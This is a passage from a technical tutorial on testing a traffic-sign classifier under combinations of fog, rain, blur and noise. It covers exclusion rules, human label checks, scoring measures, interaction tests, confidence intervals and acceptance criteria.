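| Blur | 45 | none added | |
| Noise | 175 | 35 | 5.0 |
| Fog and noise | 53 | 34 | 1.6 |
| Blur and noise | 45 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Fog, blur and noise | 14 | 34 | 0.4 |

Each degradation alone leaves the digits visible. With all three, the strokes are only 14 steps darker than the background, which varies by 34 steps from pixel to pixel. People can see a faint line by averaging along it, but the gap that distinguishes a 3 from an 8 is only a pixel or two high on this sign.

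At 10 m, the same combination leaves a contrast of 57 against noise of 35, and the sign has 16 times as many pixels, so most people could probably read it. Deleting the whole dataset would lose good images of near signs, but keeping all of it would count unreadable distant signs as the classifier's errors. The tester should split each dataset into bands by sign width and decide separately whether to keep each band.

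### Writing exclusion rules

Software testers call a rule that excludes combinations a constraint. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2019) describes several ways to write one, including a list of forbidden combinations and an "if this, then that" statement. It also distinguishes hard constraints, which rule out tests that can't run, from soft ones, which rule out tests the tester considers unnecessary. A program can apply any mixture of fog, rain, blur and noise, so a wrong exclusion rule won't cause a crash that reveals it. The record should therefore state the reason for each rule and who accepted it.

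The first rule in the running example comes from the camera. Blur at level 3 assumes the longer dusk exposure, which we suppose the camera uses only at noise levels 2 and 3. In better light the exposure is half as long and blur reaches at most level 2, so the rule removes combinations of level 3 blur with noise below level 2. The second rule comes from the makers. Suppose they add a condition to the operating domain that the driver takes over when rainfall exceeds 5 mm per hour in poor light.

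```
outside the domain if blur = 3 and noise is 0 or 1    (exposure time)
outside the domain if rain = 3 and noise is 2 or 3    (driver takes over)
```

Each rule forbids two pairs of levels, and each pair appears in 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, so each rule excludes 32 combinations. No combination breaks both rules, because the first applies only in good light and the second only in poor light. Together they exclude 64, which leaves 256 − 64 = 192. When rules overlap, adding up their exclusions counts some combinations twice, so it's safer to have the program check every combination and print the total.

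Rules can also combine to exclude a pair of levels that nobody meant to exclude. The longest blur requires poor light and the heaviest rain requires good light, so together these rules exclude the heaviest rain with the longest blur. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general pattern: if the first setting requires the second and the second requires the third, then the first requires the third. To find such cases, the program can list every pair of levels that appears in none of the remaining combinations. Here it would list five pairs, although the rules name only four, and the tester can ask the makers about the fifth.

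Published methods offer less help with deciding whether a rule is correct. Of the 129 papers that Wu and colleagues reviewed, 106 were about generating tests that obey given rules, and only a few were about finding or maintaining the rules.

The 64 excluded datasets are still worth keeping, although low scores on them don't count as failures. One of them, (0, 0, 3, 0), is the only dataset with the longest blur and no other transformation, so the tester needs it to measure that blur's effect alone.

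### Rare combinations stay in

It would be a mistake to add a third rule that excludes combinations for being rare, such as the heaviest rain with the densest fog, because a large fleet could still encounter them. Thick fog takes up 0.01% of driving time, if the North American figure from earlier applies. If heavy rain takes up 1% and the two are independent, they coincide for one-millionth of driving time. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving an hour a day, covers 3.65 million hours a year, so it would spend between three and four hours in both and pass about 220 signs at one sign a minute. The true number could be much higher or lower, because fog and rain are not independent.

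A rule that excludes a combination must be based on a mechanism that prevents it, such as an exposure setting or a handover to the driver. Rarity can justify giving a dataset less weight in an average, but not removing it, and its score should still be reported separately.

### Asking people what the sign says

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines a valid input as one that a person who knows the subject can confidently label from the classifier's list. This is close to label validity, but a person can confidently choose the wrong label. In the study, 220 people assessed images from five programs that generate difficult test images. For photographs of house numbers, people recognised 90% of one program's images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit.

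Fog and noise should change far fewer labels than a program that searches for images the classifier gets wrong and uses a generative model that can redraw the digit. But blur can close the gaps in a 3 on a sign and make it look like an 8. Assessors should therefore name the sign, with "can't tell" as an option, and shouldn't see the original label. If they were asked only whether the sign is readable, they would say yes to a 3 that now looks like an 8.

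The main question for a human check is how much degradation people tolerate. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured this with about 2,000 participants and eight families of transformations. Participants saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further visual processing, and chose "car" or "not car". For each family, the researchers made 1,000 degraded photographs from ImageNet and had five people judge each one. They collected 40,000 answers on degraded images and as many on the originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph.

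A setting such as "brightness +50" can ruin a bright image and improve a dark one, so Hu and colleagues measured the visual change in each image instead:

$$\Delta_v = 1 - \text{VIF}(x, x').$$

VIF (visual information fidelity) estimates how much of the information in the original image $x$ survives in the degraded image $x'$. A visual change of 0 means no visible loss, and 1 means no information is left. The researchers set the visual change to 0 if the degradation was invisible or improved the image. They then sorted the images by visual change and found the point at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals. They repeated this for four families on CIFAR-10, a dataset of low-resolution photographs.

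| Family | Tolerated visual change, ImageNet | Tolerated visual change, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Shifted colour channels | 0.82 | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | |

(For brightness on ImageNet, the paper's text gives 0.80 in place of its table's 0.87.)

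People tolerated a lot of degradation, but a tester can't apply these numbers to traffic signs. Spotting a car is much easier than telling an 80 from a 30, because a car's outline would survive a blur that removes the digits. The limits were also lower for all four families on the small images, and a sign 15 pixels wide is smaller still. Hu and colleagues set a 200-millisecond time limit to make the comparison between people and networks fair. A label check is meant to establish whether the information is in the image at all, so the assessor should have unlimited time.

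The experiment also tested each family of transformations separately. The visual change in an image with both blur and noise is easy to calculate, but the tolerated value ranges from 0.48 to 0.98 depending on the family. Nobody knows which value applies to the mixture, so people have to look at the combined images.

A larger follow-up, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), suggests one way to reduce the work. In it, 7,718 participants sorted images with 14 kinds of degradation into 16 categories. Some kinds, such as different types of noise, affected people in much the same way but affected networks differently. A tester with three noise filters could therefore run the human check on one of them, but would still have to test the classifier on all three.

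### Image-quality scores

Calculating a score for every combination is much cheaper than asking people. Arif and colleagues did so for all 1,296 combinations of four families, each at six levels, in four image tasks, including traffic signs. They used Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which passes the clean and degraded images through a network trained on photographs and measures the distance between the two sets of internal features. A higher value means the degraded images look less like the clean ones.

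In one task, images generally seemed valid up to a KID of about 0.06. KID was more informative in that task than the sum of the levels. For example, two versions of the same image both had levels that summed to 10. The version with four active families, at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, had a KID of 0.043 and was probably valid, while the version with three active families had a KID of 0.088 and probably wasn't.

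Other examples were less encouraging. Images with equal scores included some that a person could identify and some that nobody could, and some with worse scores were easier to identify than others with better ones. Arif and colleagues therefore don't discard severe combinations in advance. They report the score next to the accuracy and leave the cut-off to someone who knows the application. (They can also predict the quality of untested combinations from simpler ones.)

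Switching to another score probably won't solve this. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared five image similarity measures on 500 image pairs at each intensity. Some matched human or network accuracy for rotations and shifts, others for colour changes, but none matched it for every type of transformation.

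Riccio and Tonella tested automatic validators, which learn what the training images look like and reject anything too different. The validators' decisions matched people's 78% of the time, but one validator rejected 59 of 99 slightly noisy handwritten digits, all of which people had accepted. Foggy signs are meant to look different from clear ones, so a validator trained on clear signs would tend to reject the images needed for the test. Scores and validators are useful for deciding which datasets people should look at first.

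### Letting the classifier decide

*A Combinatorial Approach to Testing Deep Neural Network-based Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Chandrasekaran, Lei and colleagues, uses the networks under test to check which transformations are valid. Three networks predicted a steering angle from a road image, on a scale from −1 to 1. For each starting image, the researchers tried 70 transformations (seven types at ten settings) and kept only those that changed every network's output by at most 0.1, or 2.5 degrees of steering. They then combined the remaining transformations. For one image, 48, 57 and 33 transformations were within the limit for the three networks respectively, and 28 were within it for all three.

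The filtering was meant to avoid false alarms, since rotating a road image may change the correct steering angle and nobody had labelled the rotated images. The method filters single transformations, so it can still find failures that appear only when they are combined.

For a sign classifier, though, the check is circular. Suppose a person can easily read an 80 in level 3 fog, but the classifier classifies it as a 30. The output has changed, so the filter marks the fog as invalid and removes the failure from the test. The filter removes more failures for a fragile classifier than for a robust one, so the fragile classifier gets an easier test.

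The filter can also make the opposite mistake and keep an image in which nobody can see anything, as long as the network's output stays the same. It kept 48 and 50 of the 70 transformations for the starting images with nearly straight steering, but only 28 and 16 for those with the sharpest turns. One possible explanation is that the network steers roughly straight when the road isn't visible. Its output on a straight road would then barely change however bad the image got, and the filter would keep the image. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

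### When nobody can read the sign

Suppose the assessors can't read the distant sign in combination (3, 0, 3, 3), and the classifier outputs "speed limit 80" when the sign shows 30. People disagree about whether this output is a fault.

Hu and colleagues' requirement covers only changes that leave human performance unaffected. It therefore doesn't treat a wrong answer as a fault when the image contains too little information to be classified correctly except by luck. The requirement is still demanding for the changes it covers, since none of the 13 networks they tested met it with 95% confidence.

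Images that cannot be labelled may still matter, because the vehicle will still drive in conditions such as thick fog. Riccio and Tonella contrast classifiers with a square root function, which should report an error when given a negative number. An animal classifier shown a car will instead label it as an animal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe an image of a winter sunset that may be completely black after darkening. They exclude such an image from their own test but say it is still important to test dark scenes in other ways.

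The second answer is more convincing for a safety test. It requires the classifier to abstain on unreadable images, which means returning "no reading" instead of a label. A simple way to do this is to have the classifier abstain when its confidence in its best label is below a threshold fixed before the test. Abstaining on a distant sign often does little harm, since a car at 50 km/h covers the 30 m between the far and near positions in about two seconds, and the classifier can then try again.

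The tester can therefore give each size band of each combination one of three marks:

| Mark | Conditions | Acceptable result | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must classify | In the domain, and people can read the sign | Correct label | Wrong label or no reading |
| May abstain | In the domain, but people can't read it reliably | Correct label or no reading | Wrong label |
| Outside the domain | An exclusion rule applies | Any, recorded for information | None counted |

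The combination (3, 0, 3, 3) would probably be "must classify" at 10 m and "may abstain" at 40 m. A classifier can't pass by always abstaining, because it would fail the 10 m case. The assessors have to finish before anyone sees the classifier's answers, or there will be pressure to relabel its failures as "may abstain".

If many bands end up there, retraining may not fix the problem. The makers have promised that the classifier will work in conditions where the camera doesn't capture enough of the sign, so they need a better camera or a narrower domain.

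### Auditing a sample

The tester can't check 3.2 million images by hand and doesn't need to, because an image that is readable at one combination will nearly always be readable at any combination that is no more severe in any family. After the two exclusion rules, every remaining combination is at least as mild in every family as one of two combinations, (3, 2, 3, 3) or (3, 3, 2, 1). If people can read the smallest signs in both of those datasets, the tester can mark all 192 combinations "must classify".

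Suppose two assessors each name the signs in 300 randomly chosen images from one size band of one of these datasets, and both get every one right. The share of valid images in the whole band could still be slightly below 100%. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the lower end of a 95% interval as

$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2} = \frac{300}{303.84} \approx 98.7\%$$

when all $n$ sampled images are valid. (An exact one-sided calculation, $0.05^{1/300}$, gives 99.0%.) So up to about 1.3% of the labels could be invalid. That hardly matters if the classifier scores 80% against a requirement of 95%, but it does if the score misses the requirement by half a point. If six of the 300 images were invalid, the lower end would drop to 95.7%.

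Spreading the 300 images over all 192 combinations would be a much weaker check. If one combination were completely unreadable, a random sample of 300 images would have a 21% chance of containing none from it.

Some of the German signs are hard to read even before degradation, so the assessors should also identify the signs in a sample of clean images. If they misread 1% of those, a similar error rate on the degraded images is little evidence that the fog made the signs harder to read. Riccio and Tonella discarded any image on which their two assessors disagreed about validity, which removed about a quarter to a third of the images in some sets of house numbers. In a safety audit, an image that two people read differently should count as invalid, because at least one of them misread it.

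If the smallest signs fail the audit at (3, 2, 3, 3), the tester marks that band "may abstain" and lowers one family at a time by one level, giving (2, 2, 3, 3), (3, 1, 3, 3), (3, 2, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 3, 2). Each audit requires 600 answers, which takes about half an hour at three seconds an answer.

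## Scoring the classifier across the grid

The classifier now labels every image in all 256 datasets, and the tester saves the answers in a table with 12,630 rows, one for each source image, and 256 columns, one for each combination. The marks from the label audit determine which answers count as errors, and the exclusion rules leave 192 combinations that affect whether the classifier passes.

Each column gives one accuracy, $A(\sigma)$. A list of 192 scores is too long to base a decision on, so the tester has to summarise it, and the choice of summary can change which classifier looks safer.

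### Two classifiers with the same average

Suppose the tester runs two classifiers, P and Q, on the earlier toy grid of fog and motion blur, with 1,000 images per dataset. Each cell shows P's accuracy, then Q's, in percent.

| | Blur 0 | Blur 1 | Blur 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog 0** | 99 / 99 | 97 / 99 | 95 / 98 |
| **Fog 1** | 97 / 99 | 95 / 98 | 93 / 95 |
| **Fog 2** | 95 / 98 | 93 / 95 | 91 / 74 |

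Classifier P gets steadily worse as the images degrade. Classifier Q is better almost everywhere but fails badly when dense fog and long blur occur together. Each makes 450 errors in 9,000 answers.

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Worst combination | 91% | 74% |
| Combinations below 90% | 0 | 1 |
| Combinations below 94% | 3 | 1 |
| Images right in all nine datasets | 89% | 73% |
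| Stop signs read as speed limits | 12 | 2 |
| Average weighted by frequency | 98.1% | 98.9% |

If the requirement is 90% in every combination, P passes and Q fails. If it is 94%, both fail, and P fails in more combinations than Q.

The share of images that survive every combination is

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(T_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\right].$$

The share of images that a classifier gets right in every dataset can't be higher than its accuracy on the worst combination, and it is lower if some images it gets right there fail in another dataset. Engstrom and colleagues measured a score of this kind, 31%, under 775 shifts and rotations. The measure is good for finding fragile signs, but adding datasets can lower it and never raise it, so scores are comparable only between classifiers tested on the same grid.

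All of these measures except the count of stop signs treat every error alike. Reading a stop sign as a speed limit can send the car through a junction, whereas reading an 80 as a 70 costs a little time. One remedy is to give each kind of error a cost $c(y, \hat{y})$, where $y$ is the sign and $\hat{y}$ is the answer, and average the costs:

$$C(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c\bigl(y_i, f(T_\sigma(x_i))\bigr).$$

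With a weight of 100 for a stop sign read as a speed limit and 1 for any other error, P's total over the nine datasets is 12 × 100 + 438 = 1,638 and Q's is 2 × 100 + 448 = 648. But there is no clear reason to choose 100 over 50 or 1,000. A separate limit on each dangerous kind of error is easier to defend, and it prevents a classifier from making up for missed stop signs with good results elsewhere.

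Similar averages with different minimums also occur in practice. For *Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation*, Dai and Berleant trained AlexNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-19 on nine versions of their training data. They ran each of the 27 resulting classifiers on 69 test sets of small photographs with random black and white pixels, Gaussian noise or rotation, alone and in pairs. VGG-19 averaged 91.13% after training on clean images and 91.18% after training on images with both kinds of noise, but its lowest score was 86.38% in the first case and 88.94% in the second.

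The paper gives the size of each test set as 500 images, but every clean, minimum and maximum score is a multiple of 0.02%, which requires 5,000 images. Perhaps there were 500 in each of the ten classes. With 5,000 images, a gap of 2.6 points is too large to be due to chance.

Dai and Berleant also measure how steady a classifier's accuracy is across test sets, using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean. This measure is risky to use alone because a classifier can be consistently mediocre. The steadiest of the 27 classifiers, a ResNet-50 trained on doubly noisy images, had a coefficient of 0.12%, but its best accuracy on any test set was 82.18%. The ResNet-50 trained on clean images scored at least 85.46% on every test set.

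### Weighting by how often conditions occur

An unweighted average score depends on how the tester built the grid. Most of the 256 combinations apply three or four families of transformations at once, so the average mainly reflects performance in very bad weather. Adding another mild level of fog would raise the average without any change to the classifier.

The alternative is to weight each combination by the share of driving time it takes up:

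$$\bar{A}_w = \sum_\sigma w_\sigma A(\sigma), \qquad \sum_\sigma w_\sigma = 1.$$

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average performance across corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruption families equal weight.

The last row of the table of measures is calculated with clear air 97% of the time, light fog 2% and dense fog 1%. Blur is at levels 0, 1 and 2 for 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, independently of fog. The combination of dense fog and long blur has a weight of 0.001, and Q scores higher than P even though it misreads a quarter of the signs in those conditions. The effect is stronger with real frequencies. If thick fog is present for 0.01% of driving time, a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to zero in thick fog loses less than 0.01 percentage points of its weighted average.

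Overall miss rates from field data also depend on how often each condition was recorded. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a detector using cameras and laser scanners missed 0.72% of signs in fog, 0.67% by day and 0.17% at night. Most of the recordings are from daytime, so the overall miss rate mainly reflects daytime driving.

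A frequency-weighted average is the right measure for estimating how many signs a fleet will misread in a year. It is a poor basis for passing a classifier, because a classifier can score well on it while failing in rare conditions such as dense fog, when drivers still need it to work. The tester should report the average alongside the score for the worst combination.

### Finding the boundary

The people who define the operating domain will also want to know where accuracy falls below the requirement. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, measure this for one family at a time. They increase the intensity in steps of 2.5% of its maximum, record where a detector's output on each image first changes, and average the results over 100 images. Across seven kinds of weather and lighting, the average was 71.9% of maximum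 intensity for Faster R-CNN, about 43% for two versions of YOLO, and 39.6% for Detectron2.

In fog, Faster R-CNN first failed at an average intensity of 70%, and Pettersen and Zhu suggest that relying on it above that intensity is dangerous. That limit is too high for safety, because half the images have already failed by then if the first failures are spread evenly around the average. The intensity at first failure also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.1 points for Detectron2 in fog. A better limit would be the visibility at which 1% or 5% of images have failed.

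Pettersen and Zhu's rain results suggest that a sudden drop in confidence can come from the image transformation rather than the detector. The confidence of all four detectors dropped suddenly at rain intensities of about 40% and 60%. Different networks are unlikely to share the same two weak points, so Pettersen and Zhu attribute the drops to the program that draws the rain.

With four families, the boundary is a list of combinations. The most useful ones are the mildest failures, where lowering any active family by one level brings accuracy back above the requirement. At a requirement of 90%, Q has only one such failure, dense fog with long blur. At 94%, P has two, light fog with long blur and dense fog with short blur. In the running example, an entry such as (2, 0, 2, 1) means that the classifier fails at 180 m visibility with medium blur and slight noise, even without rain.

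The list is reliable only if accuracy keeps falling as the levels rise. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, found that average error rose with severity for all 23 of its degradations, but notes that this may not be true of every image or program. If the classifier scores clearly better at a higher level than at a lower one, the tester should check the images first.

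### Testing for interactions

Q's 74% reflects an interaction between dense fog and long blur, since neither does much harm alone. To find interactions in a large grid, the tester needs to predict the combined effect two transformation families would have if they acted independently.

The relative accuracy $R(\sigma) = A(\sigma)/A(0,\dots,0)$ is the same ratio as in the overlap score. If fog alone leaves 0.9 of the clean accuracy and blur alone leaves 0.8, then blur should spoil a fifth of the images that are still readable in fog:

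$$R(\text{fog, blur}) = R(\text{fog}) \times R(\text{blur}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72.$$

A third family with a relative accuracy of 0.7 would lower the prediction to 0.504. Arif and colleagues use the same numbers but multiply the raw accuracies instead of the relative ones, which counts the errors on clean images more than once. At a clean accuracy of 97.6%, their formula would predict 95.3% for two families that don't reduce accuracy.

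Ratios also make it easier to compare groups of images with different clean scores. In *GRAPE-Bench* (2026), a test of questions about videos, a partly blocked view through glass lowered scores by 27.1 points on basic questions and 14.0 on harder ones. *GRAPE-Bench* attributes the smaller drop to the models' lower initial scores on the harder questions, which left less room to fall.

Suppose the sign classifier gets 12,000 of the clean images right, and the tester tracks only those images. The classifier still gets 10,800 of them right with fog at level 3, and 9,600 with either blur at level 2 or noise at level 3.

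| | Fog with blur | Fog with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the product | 8,640 (0.72) | 8,640 (0.72) |
| Measured | 7,440 (0.62) | 9,360 (0.78) |
| Difference in standard errors | −24 | +15 |

The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is $\sqrt{0.72 \times 0.28 / 12{,}000} = 0.0041$, so both results are far outside what chance would produce.

The saved answers give more information than the product does. Fog alone causes 1,200 failures and blur alone causes 2,400. If every image that failed under the combination had also failed under fog or blur alone, there would be at most 3,600 failures, and the classifier would get at least 8,400 images right. It got 7,440 right, so it misread at least 960 signs under the combination that it had read correctly under fog alone and blur alone. The tester should look at these first.

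The classifier does better than predicted on fog with noise because the two families cause failures on many of the same images. Fog alone causes 1,200 failures and noise alone causes 2,400. Together they cause 2,640, which is 960 fewer than the sum, as would happen if 960 small, distant signs fail under each family alone. This isn't good news about the classifier, because noise alone already causes most of the failures.

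Differences in sign size can also make the product wrong, even when fog and blur don't interact. Suppose half the signs are near and half are far. With fog, the classifier still gets 1.0 of the near signs and 0.8 of the far ones right. With blur from forward travel, it gets 0.6 of the near signs and 1.0 of the far ones right. The overall figures are again 0.9 for fog and 0.8 for blur, so their product is 0.72. But if the two effects are independent within each group, the combined figures are 0.6 for near signs and 0.8 for far ones, which average 0.70. The tester should therefore calculate the product separately for each size band.

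To test many combinations together, Arif and colleagues add up the squared differences, each divided by its expected variance:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{\sigma} \frac{(\hat{r}_\sigma - r_\sigma)^2}{r_\sigma(1 - r_\sigma)/N}.$$

Here $r_\sigma$ is the prediction, $\hat{r}_\sigma$ is the measured score and $N$ is the number of images. If the families are independent, the sum should be close to the number of combinations. For the 54 combinations with two active families, a sum above 72 would occur by chance 5% of the time.

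This test is too sensitive for a large test set. At a predicted accuracy of 90% with 12,630 images, a difference of only 0.4 points in each combination gives a total of about 121, which is enough to reject independence. The test also treats the predictions as exact and the 54 results as separate experiments, although all 54 come from the same images. A list of the interactions by size, with an interval for each, is more informative, and those that exceed a point or two are worth following up.

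### What other studies found

Arif and colleagues tested five tasks, including one on German signs with darkening, video errors, blur and overexposure. Across these tasks, scores fell and spread further apart as more families became active. They also found that multiplying the separate effects became less reliable as the combinations grew larger and more severe.

Dai and Berleant's earlier study is weaker evidence about interactions. The networks trained on clean images scored between 91% and 95% on the clean test set and between 83% and 86% on their worst test set. The published table doesn't identify the worst sets, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from pairing two degradations.

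*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) covers a related question on a much larger scale, with 26 methods and over 100,000 trained models. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. The study created three kinds. In the first, the training data contained a misleading link, such as nearly all squares being red. In the second, some colours were rare in the training data, and in the third, some were missing.

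Two or three shifts together usually did more harm than one. The exception was the misleading link, which lowered accuracy so much that adding the other shifts made almost no difference. It was also harder alone than the other two combined. Jeon and colleagues could make this comparison with equal amounts of data mainly on two of their eight datasets, and none of the shifts involves fog or blur. Still, the pattern matches the fog and noise example, where the more damaging family leaves little accuracy for the other to reduce.

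*Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that take several kinds of input, such as text and images. When two or more inputs were degraded together, the combined loss was smaller than the sum of the separate losses by 0.94 to 22.62 points on average, depending on the type of combination. However, a sum predicts a larger loss than a product does. For separate losses of 10 and 20 points, the sum predicts a loss of 30 and the product predicts 28, so a measured loss of 29 would be smaller than the sum predicts but larger than the product predicts.

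The closest study to the running example comes from NIST, the US standards institute. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) simulated a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph. They combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog and two sun angles with four degrees of obstruction, for $3^5 \times 4 = 972$ scenarios. The average confidence of five detectors had to reach 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 m, and then stay at or above that level.

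In clear weather, the detectors passed easily when nothing blocked the sign, but when a parked ambulance partly covered it, they reached 0.75 only about 13 m away. Adding cloud, rain, fog and darkness reduced that distance to 11 or 12 m. The ambulance alone caused most of the delay, although Vassilev and colleagues describe the effect as compounding.

A second set of 1,056 harsher scenarios includes a clearer case of one condition making another worse. When the researchers altered a stop sign's colour, contrast and texture, confidence at the stopping distance was about 0.40 in bright, clear conditions and 0.02 in thick fog with a low sun. They describe eight difficult scenarios in detail, but none combines bad weather with a normal, unobstructed sign, so we can't use them to calculate the product.

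In these studies, some pairs of transformations hurt performance much more than either transformation alone, while others have about the same effect as the worse of the two. These results are good reason to test combinations, but they are little help in predicting their effects.

### How precise the scores are

A score of 95% on 12,630 images is an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on all signs of that kind. If the images are independent, a 95% confidence interval extends

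$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{12{,}630}} = 0.0038,$$

or about 0.4 points, on either side. If the classifier makes no errors at all, the upper limit on its error rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/12630}$, about 0.024%.

Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about 13 of the 256 will miss. The combination with the lowest score probably scored low partly by chance. If the true accuracy were 95% in all 256 datasets and their errors were independent, the lowest score would typically be about 94.5%. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of intervals, which widens each one from 0.38 to 0.72 percentage points on either side.

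The datasets aren't independent, however, because they all come from the same source images. The average number of misses is still 13, but the misses tend to occur together. If the test images are slightly easier than usual, all 256 scores are likely to be too high.

For the same reason, the 3,233,280 answers are not independent. If the classifier misreads a clean sign, it will usually misread that sign in the other 255 datasets too, and those errors add little information about other signs. Treating the answers as independent would give the overall average a margin of error of only ±0.024 percentage points. It is sounder to calculate the share of the 256 answers that are right for each image, then base the margin on how much those shares vary between images. If they have a standard deviation of 0.15, the margin is $1.96 \times 0.15/\sqrt{12{,}630}$, or ±0.26 percentage points, about eleven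 times wider.

Even the source images aren't fully independent, because they show only 421 physical signs. A sign with a faded digit will be hard to classify in all thirty of its images. If errors on images of the same sign have a correlation of 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + 29 \times 0.3 = 9.7$. The 12,630 images then give only as much precision as about 1,300 independent ones, and the interval for one dataset widens from ±0.4 to ±1.2 percentage points. If the classifier makes no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of physical signs that could cause one is $1 - 0.05^{1/421}$, or about 0.7%.

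Resampling, or bootstrapping, takes care of these dependencies without any formula for them. The program draws source images at random with repeats and keeps all 256 answers for each one it draws. For the German images, it should draw whole physical signs, as follows:

1. Draw 421 signs from the 421, allowing repeats, and take all thirty images of each with their saved answers.
2. Recalculate the accuracy for all 192 combinations in the domain. For each, subtract the original score and divide by its standard error (the standard deviation of that accuracy over all the draws). Record the largest of the 192 results.
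3. Repeat this 2,000 times and find the value $c$ that 95% of the recorded results stay below.
4. For each combination, subtract $c$ standard errors from the original score to get its lower limit.

The tester can then be about 95% confident that all 192 lower limits hold at once. Resampling doesn't require running the classifier again, and the same draws also give intervals for the average, the interactions and the share of images classified correctly under every combination. Resampling fails only where the classifier makes no errors, because every draw then gives a perfect score, so the tester uses the zero-error formula there.

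Using the same images at every level also makes small drops in accuracy easier to detect, because it removes the variation between easy and hard images. Suppose accuracy falls from 95.0% to 94.7% between two levels of fog, with 50 images changing from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The net loss of 38 images is almost five times its standard error of $\sqrt{62} = 7.9$, ignoring repeated signs, even though the confidence intervals for the two accuracies overlap.

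### Writing the acceptance criterion

The tester and the makers should agree in writing on what counts as a pass before anyone sees a score. Otherwise, someone who prefers P can cite the worst combination and someone who prefers Q the weighted average, both correctly.

The requirement should come from what the vehicle needs to do. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance, in metres, from the speed $s$ in km/h, the reaction time $r$ in seconds and the friction $f$ of the road:

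$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}.$$

At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of one second and the cited friction coefficient of 0.75 for dry asphalt, the car needs 27 m to stop. At that distance, a stop sign is 22 pixels wide in the example camera's image. A correct reading at 10 m comes too late for the car to stop at the sign, so the usual argument that the classifier can try again doesn't apply to stop signs closer than 27 m.

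With their figure of 0.25 for wet asphalt, the distance is 54 m and the sign is only 11 pixels wide. The smallest images in the test set are 15 pixels wide, so the test can't show whether the car would stop in time in the rain. The makers have to add smaller images or lower the speed limit for wet roads. (Vassilev and colleagues kept the dry-road distance in their rainy scenarios, which makes their rule too lenient there.)

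The test set may also contain too few physical stop signs to demonstrate a low error rate. Suppose 270 of the 12,630 images show stop signs, with thirty images of each of nine signs. Even if the classifier reads all nine correctly in every dataset, up to 28% of stop signs could still cause an error, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% do, at the same confidence level, takes 299 different signs with no failures.

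A criterion for the running example could then read:

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Datasets | The 192 combinations in the domain, with levels, seeds and marks fixed |
| Accuracy | At least 95% on "must classify" images in every combination, using the joint lower limits |
| Wrong labels | At most 1% of "may abstain" images in any combination |
| Stop signs | None read as a speed limit in any dataset, on at least 299 different signs |
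| Interactions | Investigate any result more than 2 points below the product |
| Reported only | Weighted average, and the datasets outside the domain |

Under the accuracy rule, a classifier has to score about 96.8% in a combination to show that its true accuracy there is at least 95%. This figure assumes a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same sign and uses the simple correction for 192 combinations. A team that finds this too demanding can narrow the intervals by filming more signs, but adding more degraded copies of the existing ones won't help.

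The document should also cover what happens after a failure. If the team retrains the classifier and repeats the test on the same images until it passes, the final version may have adapted to those images. Even with new images each time, if ten unsafe versions each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The makers should therefore keep a second set of signs that the developers never see, use it only for the final test, and record every attempt.

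## Testing fewer combinations when the full grid is too large

The running example's 256 datasets take less than an hour on a fast sign classifier, but testing six families on a slower network would take 37 days. A tester without that much time can run fewer combinations or use fewer images in each. Any shortcut can miss failures, and some miss more than others for the same running time.

### Testing only the most severe settings

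The shortcut that needs the fewest datasets is to test only the worst conditions in the operating domain. In the running example, these are the two combinations used in the label audit, (3, 2, 3, 3) and (3, 3, 2, 1). If accuracy never rises when a level goes up, one of these two must have the lowest score in the domain. A classifier that scores 97% on both would then score at least 97% on the other 190, so the tester would need only 2 datasets.

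A failing score is much less informative. A classifier that scores 80% on (3, 2, 3, 3) might fail only on that combination or across half the domain, so its makers wouldn't know how far to narrow the domain.

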